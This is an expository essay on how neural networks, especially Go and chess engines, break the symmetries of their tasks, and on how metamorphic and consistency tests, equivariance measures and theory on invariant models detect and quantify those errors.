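# Symmetry violations in neural networks and what they reveal

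## Symmetry in Go, chess and neural networks

A symmetry of a task is a transformation of the input that leaves the right answer unchanged or changes it in a known way. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after it is shifted to the left. A molecule's energy stays the same when the molecule rotates, while the forces on its atoms rotate with it. Board games give the clearest examples because their rules determine exactly which transformations are symmetries. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training fits to examples. Trained networks often break symmetries that their task obeys. For example, a Go network may estimate one chance of winning for a position and a different one for the same position rotated by 90 degrees. Even without knowing the true value, we can tell that at least one of the estimates is wrong.

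### The symmetries of the two games

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround territory. A player captures connected enemy stones by filling the last of their liberties, the empty points next to them. These rules don't depend on which side of the board is the left or the top. In *Learning the game of Go with Internal Symmetry Networks*, Blair builds all the symmetries of the board from two operations. With the centre of the board at (0, 0), a quarter turn sends the point (a, b) to (−b, a), and a reflection sends it to (−a, b). Combining them yields eight transformations: four rotations, counting the one that does nothing, and four reflections. Applying any two of the eight in succession gives one of the eight, and each can be undone by one of the eight. A set of symmetries with these properties is called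 a symmetry group.

The orbit of a position is the set of all versions of it that the symmetry group produces. Most Go positions have an orbit of eight. An empty board has an orbit of one. A single stone on a diagonal, away from the centre, has an orbit of four, because one reflection leaves it where it is.

Chess has far less symmetry than Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced DeepMind's program AlphaZero, points out that pawns move only forward and that castling, a joint move of king and rook, differs between the two sides of the board. Rotating the board a quarter turn would make the pawns move sideways. Chess is still symmetric under an exchange of colours, which means flipping the board top to bottom, swapping black and white, and giving the move to the other player.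 It is also symmetric under left-right reflection, but only once castling is no longer possible.

A function f is invariant under a symmetry group if f(gx) = f(x) for every input x and every member g of the group, where gx is the transformed input. It is equivariant if f(gx) = g f(x). *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) uses a more general notation in which g may act differently on inputs and outputs, and invariance is the special case where g leaves outputs unchanged.

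Invariance and equivariance both apply to game networks. AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns a value, which estimates the expected result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible next move. In Go, the value should be invariant, since turning the board helps neither player. The policy should be equivariant, so if the network gives a third of its probability to a point near the upper right corner, it should give a third to the matching point near the upper left after a quarter turn counterclockwise. The Go policy has 362 entries, one for each of the 361 points and one for passing. A rotation rearranges the 361 point entries and leaves the pass entry unchanged.

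### From network to engine

Leela Chess Zero and KataGo, open-source programs for chess and Go, choose moves by combining the network with a Monte Carlo tree search, rather than simply playing the move with the highest policy probability. The search builds a tree of possible continuations. Each round starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree, favouring those with a high policy probability, a good average value so far and few earlier visits. This selection rule is called PUCT (Chessprogramming wiki, *Leela Chess Zero*). When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result is added to the average of every move along the path. The engine then plays the move with the most visits. The usual measure of search effort is the number of visits, meaning positions examined before a move. AlphaZero used 800 rounds per move during training.

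A search of this kind can correct the network, but the network also determines where the search goes. In the forum thread *Exploring LZ's search algorithm*, Spight suggested testing Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, on a position from an 1861 game. Another user ran it for 10,000 rounds, and Leela Zero spent most of them on one move and only 43 on a second. When the user played the second move and started the analysis from there, Leela Zero rated it higher, at a 46 percent chance of winning against 41. The same search software with a different network settled on the better move within a few thousand rounds.

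Stockfish, the best-known chess engine, uses alpha-beta search instead. This method passes scores back up the tree as if each side always chooses its best reply, and it skips any branch that cannot affect the choice. It depends on speed. In the experiments of Silver and colleagues, Stockfish examined 70 million positions per second, while AlphaZero examined 80,000. That version of Stockfish scored positions with a formula that its programmers wrote by hand. Later versions use a small neural network but keep alpha-beta search. One commenter in the online discussion *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* contrasts this design with AlphaZero's.

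Silver and colleagues argue that Monte Carlo tree search averages over many evaluations, so a network's errors tend to cancel, whereas alpha-beta search carries the biggest errors to the top of the tree. But errors cancel only if they point in different directions. If the network misjudges the same connected stones in every position of a subtree, the average will be wrong too.

People who look for such errors are looking for adversarial inputs, which are inputs chosen because the model gets them wrong. The classic examples are photographs with pixel changes too faint for a person to notice. Such faint changes are impossible in Go because a Go network reads the board as a stack of planes, 19-by-19 grids of zeros and ones that mark where each player's stones are now and were in recent turns. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) explains that these planes depend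 on one another, because a stone on the board now was usually there a move ago. An attacker has to use legal positions and, in a real game, reach them by legal moves.

### Why training does not produce the symmetry

It would be natural to expect a network that trains on a symmetric game to end up symmetric. The quantity that training minimises, called the loss, shows why it need not. For AlphaZero the loss on a single position is

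(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result of the game, v the network's value, π the proportions in which the search visited the moves, p the policy, and θ the weights, with c a constant that keeps them small. No term compares the output on x with the output on gx. If both versions of a position turn up in training and the network fits both well, the outputs will agree, but only as a by-product. AlphaZero's Go training ran to 21 million games, which is a tiny sample of the possible positions. Most middle-game positions in it will have come up in one orientation and never in the other seven.

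DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo Zero trained on all eight orientations of each position, a form of data augmentation that AlphaZero dropped. Gerken and Kessel note that a network that learns a symmetry from transformed examples can be expected to respect it only approximately, and only towards the end of training and on inputs that resemble the training data. They prove that the average of many very wide networks with different random starting weights becomes exactly equivariant under full augmentation, but the individual networks do not.

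Ordinary layers don't force a network to respect the symmetry of the board. A fully connected layer has a separate weight from every input point to every output point, and training starts from random values and need not make the weights paired by a reflection equal. In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, Clark and Storkey (2014) worked out which weights must match for a network to respect all the reflections of the board, which cuts the number of free weights about eightfold. After training on about 14.7 million positions, a mid-sized network predicted 36.8 percent of expert moves with this constraint and 35.0 percent without it. The gain suggests that the unconstrained network had not fully learned the symmetry on its own, though some of the gain may come from having fewer weights to fit.

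A harder test is whether a network can carry a symmetry over from one kind of object to another. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024) studies whether a network trained on some classes from every angle and others from only a few can recognise, say, a piece of furniture from an angle it lacked in training. The analysis treats infinitely wide networks, which behave like a simpler method that predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples, using a measure of similarity fixed in advance by the architecture. If that measure does not already reflect the symmetry, training on rotated examples of other objects does not help the network recognise the furniture. Real networks have finite width and adjust their measure of similarity as they train, so the theory does not establish that they fail in the same way, but the paper's experiments found the same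 failure in conventional architectures.

Designers sometimes account for a symmetry by hand, and it is easy to do this incompletely. AlphaZero's chess network always received the board from the point of view of the player to move. According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the board was flipped both vertically and horizontally for black. Together the two flips make a half turn, which leaves black's king on the opposite side of its queen from white's. A position and its colour-swapped version therefore still reached the network as different inputs. They also differed in an input plane that recorded which side was to play.

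### What convolution does and does not provide

Most Go networks consist largely of convolutional layers, which have one symmetry built in. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the board and computes a weighted sum of the neighbourhood at each point. For weights w and input x, the output at point i is the sum of w(u) · x(i + u) over all offsets u that the filter covers. If the whole input shifts, each neighbourhood moves with it, so the output shifts by the same distance, which means that convolution is equivariant to shifts.

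Rotations and reflections are different because they rearrange the points within each neighbourhood while the filter stays the same. Take a row of five points with one stone in the middle, 0 0 1 0 0, and a filter that subtracts the left neighbour from the right one. The output is 0 1 0 −1 0. The input is its own mirror image, so an equivariant layer would have to return a row that is too, but this output is not. A filter that adds the two neighbours gives 0 1 0 1 0, which is symmetric. Clark and Storkey proved that a single filter preserves a reflection only if its own weights are symmetric under that reflection. A layer can also preserve the symmetry with asymmetric filters if they come in mirrored sets and later layers treat each set evenly, but training does not guarantee this. Some, but not all, of the filters in their unconstrained network became symmetric.

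Even the shift equivariance is only approximate, because the board has an edge. A filter centred on an edge point needs values from outside the board, and these are usually set to zero, which is called zero-padding. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) compared several kinds of padding on photographs and found that zeros give a network more information about absolute position than reflecting, repeating or wrapping the image does. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024), which studies image generators, explains that zeros reveal position because a patch with many zeros must lie near the border, and a patch with zeros on two sides must lie in a corner.

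Some loss of shift equivariance is desirable in Go. Blair calls the game's shift symmetry approximate, since the same formation should be played differently near an edge or a corner. But zero-padding marks the edge less well in Go, because a zero already represents an empty point. Clark and Storkey observe that, in the first layer's input, the board appears to continue into a ring of empty points, so a stone at the edge looks like a stone in the open. The original AlphaGo avoided this problem by adding an extra plane of ones. *How to Detect Edges using ConvNets* (2016) explains that when such a plane is padded with zeros, the boundary between the ones and the zeros marks the edge of the board.

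### A plane that favoured black

AlphaGo Zero's designers left that plane out, which had a side effect. Their network took 17 planes. Sixteen held the stones of the player to move and of the opponent over the last eight turns. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes the seventeenth as all ones if black was to play and all zeros if white was. The network needs this plane to identify the colour because white receives extra points, the komi, as compensation for moving second. AlphaZero kept the same 17 planes for Go, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

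When the colour plane is padded with zeros and black is to move, a three-by-three filter of ones returns 9 in the interior of the board, 6 along an edge and 4 in a corner. When white is to move, it returns 0 everywhere. The plane was meant to encode only which colour is to move, but it also lets the first layer easily locate the edge of the board when that colour is black.

Leela Zero began as a public effort to reproduce AlphaGo Zero, and its developers noticed the asymmetry. Their documentation describes it as a slight imbalance that makes the edge easier to detect for black, but doesn't estimate how much it weakens play. The effect may be small, because layers add constants to their outputs. The first layer can therefore turn a blank plane into a uniform non-zero one, and the padding around that plane can reveal the edge to the second layer. White would then get the information only slightly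 later than black.

The correction was an eighteenth plane, all ones if white is to move and all zeros otherwise. It adds no information about the position. Leela Zero's training files still store the side to move as a single number, and the program reconstructs both planes from it. But one of the two planes is now full of ones whichever colour is to play, so the edge is equally visible to both.

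Komi goes to white, so swapping the colours changes the true value of a position, and the network's values are expected to differ. Comparing outputs after a colour swap would therefore not have exposed this flaw cleanly. Rotations and reflections leave the true value unchanged, which makes Leela Zero's violations easier to see. In *Minor AI Bug*, a thread on the Online Go Server forum, a user examined the program's review of an opening that was symmetric between the top and bottom of the board. The review listed changes in the chance of winning of −0.1 and −0.3 for one pair of mirror-image moves, and −0.4 and −0.3 for another. Each pair should have matched exactly. These figures came after a search, so unequal numbers of visits may account for part of the gap.

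The users disagreed about whether the error mattered. The one who had raised it suspected that an error this small in one position might be large in others, and proposed rotating more complicated positions to find out. A later post held that the program only has to find the best move, so the accuracy of its estimate doesn't matter. Both could be right about different violations. A fitted function will always have small errors, and one that only changes the choice between two equally good moves is harmless. But a network may also have learned a collection of partial rules instead of a concept such as whether a set of stones can be captured. Those rules would work for the shapes and orientations it was trained on and fail on others, and an opponent could exploit the failures. The question is when a symmetry violation shows that a network has learned a fragile substitute for the concept, and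 when it is harmless noise.

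## Choosing transformations that leave the right answer unchanged

A mismatch between two outputs proves an error only if the transformation that links the inputs is a symmetry of the task, so the first step of any test is to find such transformations. This is easy to get wrong in board games, because the state of a game includes more than the pieces on the board.

### Testing without knowing the answer

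Software testers usually compare a program's output with the correct one. Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) point out that this fails for a chess engine that plays better than any tester, because no tester can say that one of its evaluations is wrong. Testers call this the oracle problem, and metamorphic testing is a way around it. Chen, Poon and colleagues (2021) describe the method as running the program on two or more related inputs and checking a metamorphic relation, a rule that links the right answers to those inputs. Someone who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still check that a program returns the same number for 1.3 and for π − 1.3. Zhou, Sun and colleagues proposed symmetry as a general pattern for finding such rules.

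Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the rules a common form. Let y₁, y₂, … be the unknown right answers to the inputs x₁, x₂, …. A rule pairs a condition P on the inputs with a condition Q on the answers, such that

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

A model f violates the rule if P holds for some inputs but Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …) is false. For example, if a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

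For a symmetry g, P is the statement that x₂ = gx₁. Q is y₂ = y₁ for a value and y₂ = gy₁ for a policy. The tester has to show that P implies Q, and in a board game can do so from the rules. If g matches every legal move in one position with a legal move in the other, keeps doing so as play continues, and matches wins with wins and draws with draws, then the two positions have the same value under best play, but this argument fails if even one move is unmatched.

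### Chess

Colour exchange passes this check in every chess position, provided that it covers the whole state of the game. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Color Flipping* page lists two things that have to change besides the pieces and the side to move. The two sides swap castling rights, and the en passant square moves from the sixth rank, or row, to the third or the reverse. (En passant is a rule that lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares as if it had advanced only one. The en passant square is the one it skipped.)

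After colour exchange, a score from White's point of view must change sign, while a score from the point of view of the player to move must stay the same. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of language models as chess evaluators, that testers often mix up the two.

Reflecting a chess position left to right leaves the right answer unchanged only if neither side has castling rights, because the reflection moves a king from its home on the e-file (the fifth column) to the d-file, where the rules don't allow castling. A programmer posting as michiguel in the forum thread *Position flipping* built this condition into an engine's debugging code. The code exchanged the colours of every position the engine evaluated, but reflected it left to right only if no castling was available.

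The other rotations and reflections, used without exchanging colours, also require a board without pawns, because pawns would have to move sideways or backwards. The other pieces move the same way in all four directions.

Hu and colleagues describe the resulting symmetry groups. A position without castling rights has four versions: the original, its reflection, its colour exchange, and the combination of both. Debian's copy of *evtest.c*, a test file from the chess engine Crafty, describes building these four to check the engine's evaluation. If there are no pawns either, each of the board's eight rotations and reflections can be used with or without a colour exchange, giving 16 versions.

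Reflection combined with colour exchange rotates the board by a half turn and swaps the colours. AlphaZero's chess input and an early version of Stockfish's network both used this transformation for black. The Chessprogramming wiki calls the choice strange for chess. It suits shogi (Japanese chess), which has no castling and starts the king on the central file.

### One position, field by field

Chess programs usually store a position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), a line of text with six fields. The first field lists the pieces from rank 8 down to rank 1, with capital letters for White, lowercase letters for Black and digits for runs of empty squares. In the example below, White has a king, a rook and four pawns against a king and four pawns, and Black has just moved a pawn from d7 to d5.

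| Field | Original | Colour exchange | Left-right reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces | 6k1/5ppp/8/3pP3/8/8/5PPP/4K2R | 4k2r/5ppp/8/8/3Pp3/8/5PPP/6K1 | 1k6/ppp5/8/3Pp3/8/8/PPP5/R2K4 |
| Side to move | w | b | w |
| Castling rights | K | k | none possible |
| En passant square | d6 | d3 | e6 |
| Half-moves since a capture or pawn move | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move number | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Colour exchange turns the white rook on h1 into a black rook on h8, so White's right to castle on the king's side (K) becomes Black's (k). White's en passant capture on d6 likewise becomes Black's on d3, and every other move in the original position also has a counterpart.

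The reflection puts White's king on d1 and the rook on a1. White can castle at once in the original but not in the reflection, so the two positions may differ in value. If White had already lost the right to castle, the castling field would be empty in both versions and the two positions would have the same value.

FEN omits the earlier positions of the game, although a player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time. The python-chess library also discards the move history when it transforms a board. If an engine's network takes recent positions as input, the tester has to transform those separately.

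### Go

In Go, all eight rotations and reflections are valid in every position, but the tester must apply them to the history as well as the current board. The ko rule forbids a player from immediately recapturing a stone if that would recreate the previous position, and stricter versions forbid recreating any earlier position of the whole board. Two games can therefore reach the same arrangement of stones but allow different moves. According to slides on AlphaGo Zero from Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology, this is why the network receives past positions. If the tester transforms only the current board, stones in the input appear to jump across the board between turns, which can't happen in a legal game.

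A tester who swaps the colours in a Go position must also swap the komi, the extra points given to one player. If white received 7.5 points before the swap, black must receive 7.5 after it. KataGo trained on a wide range of komi, so a tester can in principle make this change.

The same test cannot reveal a symmetry violation in Leela Zero. The program plays with one fixed komi, and its colour planes in effect indicate whether the player to move receives it. After a full exchange of colours and komi, the player to move has the same stones, faces the same opposing stones and has the same claim to komi. The correct input is therefore identical to the original, so the outputs cannot differ.

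### Exact and approximate relations

Metamorphic relations don't have to come from symmetries. Fluri and colleagues also test forced moves. If a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the expected result, so the positions before and after must have the same value. Leela Chess Zero scores each position from the perspective of the player to move, so its two scores should be exact negatives of each other. This relation is as strict as colour exchange, but it links a position to its successor rather than to a transformed copy.

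The relation for the engine's own recommended move is looser. Playing the best move should leave the value unchanged, but the engine may not recommend the best move, so a large change shows a mistake in either the evaluation or the recommendation. Fluri and colleagues expect a small change even from a good engine, on the order of 1/N where N is the number of half-moves left, because uncertainty shrinks as the game goes on. They don't count such changes as failures.

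Some relations that seem exact have exceptions. Méndez and colleagues included the rule that replacing a piece with a better one, such as a rook with a queen, cannot make the position worse for its owner. One counterexample has White's king on a1 and rook on g6, Black's lone king on h8, and Black to move. Black must play the king to h7, and White moves the rook to safety and wins. With a queen on g6 instead, Black has no legal move and is not in check, so the game is a draw by stalemate. The rule holds in most positions, but an engine that violates it may be evaluating the position correctly.

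Rewording a question for a language model is even riskier. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase forecasting questions and removed the invalid paraphrases by hand, but they acknowledge that they may have missed some. In one of their examples, the original question asks whether the share of Cavendish bananas "in global exports" will fall below half by 2035, while the paraphrase asks about "worldwide banana exports" before 2035. Read literally, only the second specifies exports of bananas, and the deadlines may be a year apart, though most people would take these as the same question.

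A change of notation can preserve the right answer exactly if it loses no information. Hu and colleagues used a template to turn the FEN string for each chess position into an English description that gives every piece, the side to move, the castling rights and the remaining fields. The right evaluation is the same for both. Converting a full game record to FEN loses information because it drops the earlier positions.

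### Soundness and coverage

A test is sound if every violation it reports is a real error. Its coverage, which Fluri and colleagues call completeness, is the share of real errors it can find. They mostly choose rules without exceptions and accept that they will find fewer errors. A tester who wants more coverage can also use rules that have exceptions and have people check each reported violation. This works when there are few violations to check and a person can judge them, which is doubtful when the engine evaluates the position better than the person does.

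Adding another exact symmetry increases coverage without this drawback. In the forum thread *testing eval*, a chess programmer called bob doubted that an evaluation could pass the four tests by colour exchange and left-right reflection but fail under a diagonal reflection. Another programmer gave a counterexample using a table of bonuses based on the square a piece stands on. Suppose a knight earns one bonus on a4, h4, a5 and h5 and a different one on d1, e1, d8 and e8. Colour exchange and left-right reflection move the knight only within each set of squares, so it gets the same bonus in all four versions. If the board has no pawns, a reflection across the diagonal from a1 to h8 exposes the error by moving the knight from a4 to d1.

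### How tests go wrong

Software can break a symmetry without the tester noticing. When python-chess reflects a board, it moves the castling rights along with the pieces, but then ignores any right that doesn't fit the standard starting squares. Hu and colleagues used the library to reflect 500 positions and to rotate another 500, without pawns, by a half turn. In 349 of the reflected pairs and 223 of the rotated pairs, the original had castling rights that its partner lacked. The other 151 reflected pairs and 277 rotated pairs were exactly equivalent. The paper discloses this and treats the mismatched pairs as equivalent only within a tolerance. A function in another library, chessops, moves the pieces but leaves the caller to update the castling rights and en passant square.

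A flawed test can still find real errors. In the forum thread *Arasan test suite with minimal depth*, Jenkins (2018) reported two bugs found with positions that Dann Corbit had posted in sets of four. The positions in each set were supposed to have the same evaluation. Another programmer found three bugs. A third then noticed that the colour-exchanged positions had the wrong castling rights, so an engine that correctly took castling into account could have failed the test.

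Using an engine to check that two positions are equivalent can discard valid tests. Hu and colleagues kept a reflected or rotated pair only if Stockfish's evaluations differed by at most 80 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) and its estimated chances of winning by at most 0.05. For colour exchange they allowed 60 centipawns. Stockfish searched to depth 10, or ten half-moves ahead, and at that depth it violates these symmetries itself. Colour exchange is valid by the rules of chess, so for those pairs the filter could remove only valid tests, and it removed the ones that Stockfish evaluated least consistently. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) shows a position from a Magnus Carlsen game that Stockfish, at depth 20, scored at +0.66 pawns before colour exchange and −2.17 after, when the second score should have been −0.66. A 60-centipawn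 filter at that depth would have discarded this pair. The filter has some use for the pairs with missing castling rights, but agreement between two shallow searches doesn't prove that the positions are equivalent.

The choice of positions matters even when the symmetry is exact. Pawnless positions are rare in master games, so Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 of them at random, each with the same four pieces for both sides. Hu and colleagues played random legal moves from the start of a game and then removed every pawn. Errors on such boards are real, but they may be weak evidence of how an engine plays in ordinary games. Martin and colleagues found that Stockfish was much more consistent on positions from real games than on Méndez and colleagues' original data, which mixed real positions with random ones, endgames and checkmate problems.

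Some of the random positions were also illegal, for example with both kings in check. An illegal position has no right answer for a symmetry to preserve, so P must include legality. In 444 of the 500 rotated positions, White's king stood on one of the two ranks where Black's pieces normally start, so a language model might fail because the board looks unfamiliar, apart from any effect of the rotation. Hu and colleagues suggest repeating the test with pawnless positions from real games in which neither side can castle, and adding quarter turns.

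## Measuring a violation and what it proves

Once a tester has a set of equivalent inputs, the next step is to reduce the network's outputs on them to a number, the equivariance error. There are several ways to do this, and each discards something. Suppose a Go network gives these values for the eight orientations of one position:

0.10, 0.20, 0.10, 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.20, 0.10

All eight should be equal.

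### Measures for board games

The largest gap is the difference between the highest and lowest outputs in the orbit, here 0.50. It reflects even a single bad output but doesn't show whether the others agree. Four outputs of 0.10 and four of 0.60 would give the same figure. The largest gap also tends to grow with the size of the orbit. If the outputs were independent draws from a normal distribution, the expected gap would be about 1.1 standard deviations for two versions and 2.8 for eight. A chess engine can therefore look worse on the eight orientations of a pawnless board than under colour exchange, which gives only two versions, even if its outputs vary equally in both tests.

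The mean gap is the average difference between pairs of versions, usually averaged again over positions. The 28 pairs in the example differ by 0.16 on average. The mean hides rare failures, because a gap of 0.01 in each of 100 positions gives the same mean as a gap of 1 in one position and none in the other 99. Some testers save time by comparing each position with only one randomly transformed copy. A tester who started from the first orientation above would miss the 0.60 six times out of seven.

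A third measure, the share of positions whose gap exceeds a threshold, depends heavily on the threshold chosen. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, using evaluations on a scale from −1 to 1. At a threshold of 0.05, two of their tests gave almost the same result: 20.2 percent of pawnless positions failed under rotation and reflection, and 19.5 percent of positions from a game database failed when the engine's recommended move was played. At 0.1, the figures were 6.1 and 2.6 percent.

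All three measures depend on the scale of the output. Halving every output halves every gap, although the network still ranks positions in the same order. Fluri and colleagues converted Stockfish's scores to Leela's range but warn that the two engines' gaps are still not directly comparable.

Measuring how often the chosen move changes avoids this problem. The tester turns each recommended move back to the original orientation and counts disagreements. This is closer to what matters in a game, but it treats a switch between two equally good moves like a switch from a good move to a blunder, and it ignores errors in the value estimate. It can also raise false alarms when the position is symmetric. On an empty Go board, a perfectly equivariant policy gives four matching corner points the same probability, and the program has to pick one. Its pick on the turned board may land on a different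 corner from its original pick when turned back, so the tester has to count matching points as the same move.

### Continuous symmetries

A photograph can turn by any angle, so no finite list covers its orbit. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure how fast the output changes as the transformation begins. If g(t) is a rotation by a small angle t, the Lie derivative of a network f at the input x is

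Lf(x) = d/dt [ g(t)⁻¹ f(g(t)x) ] at t = 0

The inverse g(t)⁻¹ turns the output back. For an image classifier, whose output should be invariant, the inverse does nothing, and the Lie derivative is the rate at which the output changes as the image starts to turn. Gruver and colleagues square this rate, divide by the number of outputs and average over a dataset. They call the result the local equivariance error.

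If the Lie derivative is zero for every input, the function is exactly equivariant under all transformations built from small steps. A zero derivative on a dataset doesn't guarantee this, because a dataset contains only some inputs. Suppose a network's output for a photograph tilted by an angle θ is cos θ. The derivative is zero on upright photographs, but turning one upside down changes the output from 1 to −1.

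Tests with larger steps can miss errors too. A pixel grid can't represent detail finer than a certain limit, and when a layer produces such detail, it appears as a false, coarser pattern, an effect called aliasing. When the image shifts by a fraction of a pixel, the false pattern moves by the wrong distance or even in the wrong direction. Gruver and colleagues point out that tests that shift images by whole pixels miss this error.

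### A lower bound on the error

The variance of the outputs within an orbit has a direct connection to the network's error. Let y be the right value, f₁, …, f₈ the eight outputs, and m their mean, called the orbit average. Each error splits into two parts:

fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − m) + (m − y)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the eight orientations gives three terms. The cross term is 2(m − y) times the average of fᵢ − m, which is zero because deviations from a mean cancel. What remains is

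average of (fᵢ − y)² = (m − y)² + average of (fᵢ − m)²

The left side is the mean squared error over the orbit, and the right side is the squared error of the orbit average plus the variance within the orbit. The derivation assumes that y is the same for all eight versions. The left side is the error the network makes in use only if all eight orientations are also equally likely.

A tester can compute the variance without knowing the correct value y. Since (m − y)² is never negative, the mean squared error is at least as large as the variance. In the example, the orbit average m is 0.20 and the variance is 0.025, so the root-mean-square error is at least about 0.16 whatever y is. If y = 0, the mean squared error is 0.065, of which 0.040 comes from the error of the orbit average and 0.025 from the variance. Replacing each output with the orbit average would remove the variance and leave a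 squared error of 0.040.

The largest gap between outputs gives a lower bound on the worst output's error. The distances from y to the highest and lowest outputs add up to at least the gap between them, so at least one of those outputs is wrong by half the gap or more, which is 0.25 in the example. This bound holds however often each orientation occurs. Stockfish's scores for the position from a Carlsen game and its colour-exchanged version differ by 1.51 pawns, so at least one of them was wrong by about 0.75 pawns or more.

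The decomposition also works for policies if the tester turns them back and then uses squared distances between lists of probabilities instead of squared differences between values. Random variation in game results doesn't affect the comparison, because it adds the same amount to the error with and without averaging.

Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) prove a weaker result for other ways of scoring errors in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*. If the loss is convex, and orientations are again equally likely, averaging over the orbit never raises the expected loss. A loss is convex if its value at the average of two outputs is never above the average of its values at those outputs. Squared error is convex, but the number of wrong decisions is not, so averaging can increase it. Suppose a classifier choosing between two classes gives the right one probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and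 0 on three equivalent images. It is right on two of them before averaging, but wrong on all three afterward, because the average probability is 0.34.

### How much a symmetric model gains

Theorists had long expected symmetric models to make smaller errors on new inputs, but many earlier results supported this only with upper limits on the error. A smaller upper limit for the symmetric model doesn't prove that it does better, since the ordinary model's error may be far below its own limit. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, proved a strict gain. They split any function into its orbit average and a remainder that averages to zero over every orbit, and showed that the function's expected squared error exceeds that of its orbit average by exactly the mean square of the remainder. This is the decomposition above, extended to equivariant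 outputs and to continuous symmetry groups such as rotations. It holds for any predictor, including a neural network, provided that the right answer has the symmetry, that transformed inputs are as likely as the originals, and that any noise in the answers averages to zero and is independent of the input.

For linear models they also calculated how large the remainder will be after training. Suppose a model fits weights to d inputs by least squares, using n examples whose inputs are independent draws from the same normal distribution with mean zero. If the noise in the answers has variance σ² and n is greater than d + 1, the expected gap is

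σ² k / (n − d − 1)

where k is the number of independent directions in the space of weights that the symmetry rules out. With 20 inputs, 121 examples and σ² = 1, the model's expected error beyond the noise is 0.20. If the symmetry only flips the sign of one input, k is 1 and averaging removes 0.01. If the right answer doesn't depend on the order of the inputs, all 20 weights must be equal, so k is 19 and averaging removes 0.19. The benefit therefore depends on how many wrong models the symmetry excludes, and it shrinks as the data grow. The formula doesn't cover neural networks.

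*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues, 2020) compares averaging with data augmentation. It proves that averaging a network's outputs never raises the expected loss when the loss is convex. It also proves that averaging tightens a PAC-Bayes bound, a guaranteed limit on the error on new data, based on the training error and how far training has moved the model from its starting assumptions. Augmentation gives steadier estimates of the error during training.

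The gain can also be measured by how much less data the model needs. A common prediction is that a model with n symmetries built in needs about n times fewer examples. *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (2023) shows that continuous symmetries can reduce the number further by lowering the dimension of the problem, for models that predict by measuring similarity to the training examples. For example, a function on the plane that is invariant under all rotations depends only on the distance from the centre, so the model has to learn a function of one variable instead of two.

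Measurements of the n-fold saving are scarce. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) trained small networks to classify points in a ring, with labels that alternated around it. The number of rotational symmetries in the task ranged from 1 to 12. Adly compared how many examples an invariant network and an ordinary one needed to reach 80 percent accuracy. If the prediction were exact, a log-log plot of the saving against the number of symmetries would have a slope of 1. The estimated slope was 1.28, but the more cautious of two confidence intervals ran from −0.63 to 1.72, and a repeat with more closely spaced training-set sizes gave −0.82. The experiment doesn't settle whether the prediction holds for neural networks.

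### When some orientations are rare

Most of these theorems assume that all orientations are equally likely, which is often untrue of real data. Suppose the position in the example occurs only in its first orientation and the right value is 0.10. The network's error in use is then zero, although the variance over the orbit is still 0.025. Replacing the output with the orbit average of 0.20 would introduce an error. The decomposition still holds if the mean and the variance both weight each orientation by its frequency. Beck and Ochs (2025), in *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning*, use a weighted average of this kind to extend generalisation guarantees to uneven data. Their results also cover shifts across an unbounded plane, for which no uniform distribution exists.

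Plain averaging can do much more damage than this. Take a task with two inputs, a and b, in which the right answer is a and flipping the sign of b is a symmetry. If b is nearly equal to a throughout the data, a linear model may learn 5a − 4b, which predicts well. Averaging over the two signs of b leaves 5a, which is five times too large. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, prove that such correlations can make the error of test-time averaging arbitrarily large. In the same setting, training on transformed copies always helps when there are more examples than inputs, but it can hurt when there are fewer.

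They also devised a test for whether some orientations are more common than others in a dataset. They trained a classifier to distinguish the original examples from randomly rotated ones. If all orientations are equally likely, the classifier can't beat 50 percent accuracy. It reached 98.3 percent on QM9, a standard collection of small molecules, and 93.9 percent on ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional shapes such as furniture.

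The consequences differed between datasets. On ModelNet40, an ordinary network trained without rotations classified 78.1 percent of the original test shapes correctly but only 16.9 percent of rotated ones. Although these symmetry violations were severe, an equivariant network classified only 60.1 percent correctly, because it can't use the information that a shape's orientation carries about its category. On QM7b, another set of molecules with strongly preferred orientations, the equivariant network cut the error in predicting a molecule's dipole moment by more than half. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that small clusters of atoms may occur in many orientations even when whole molecules do not.

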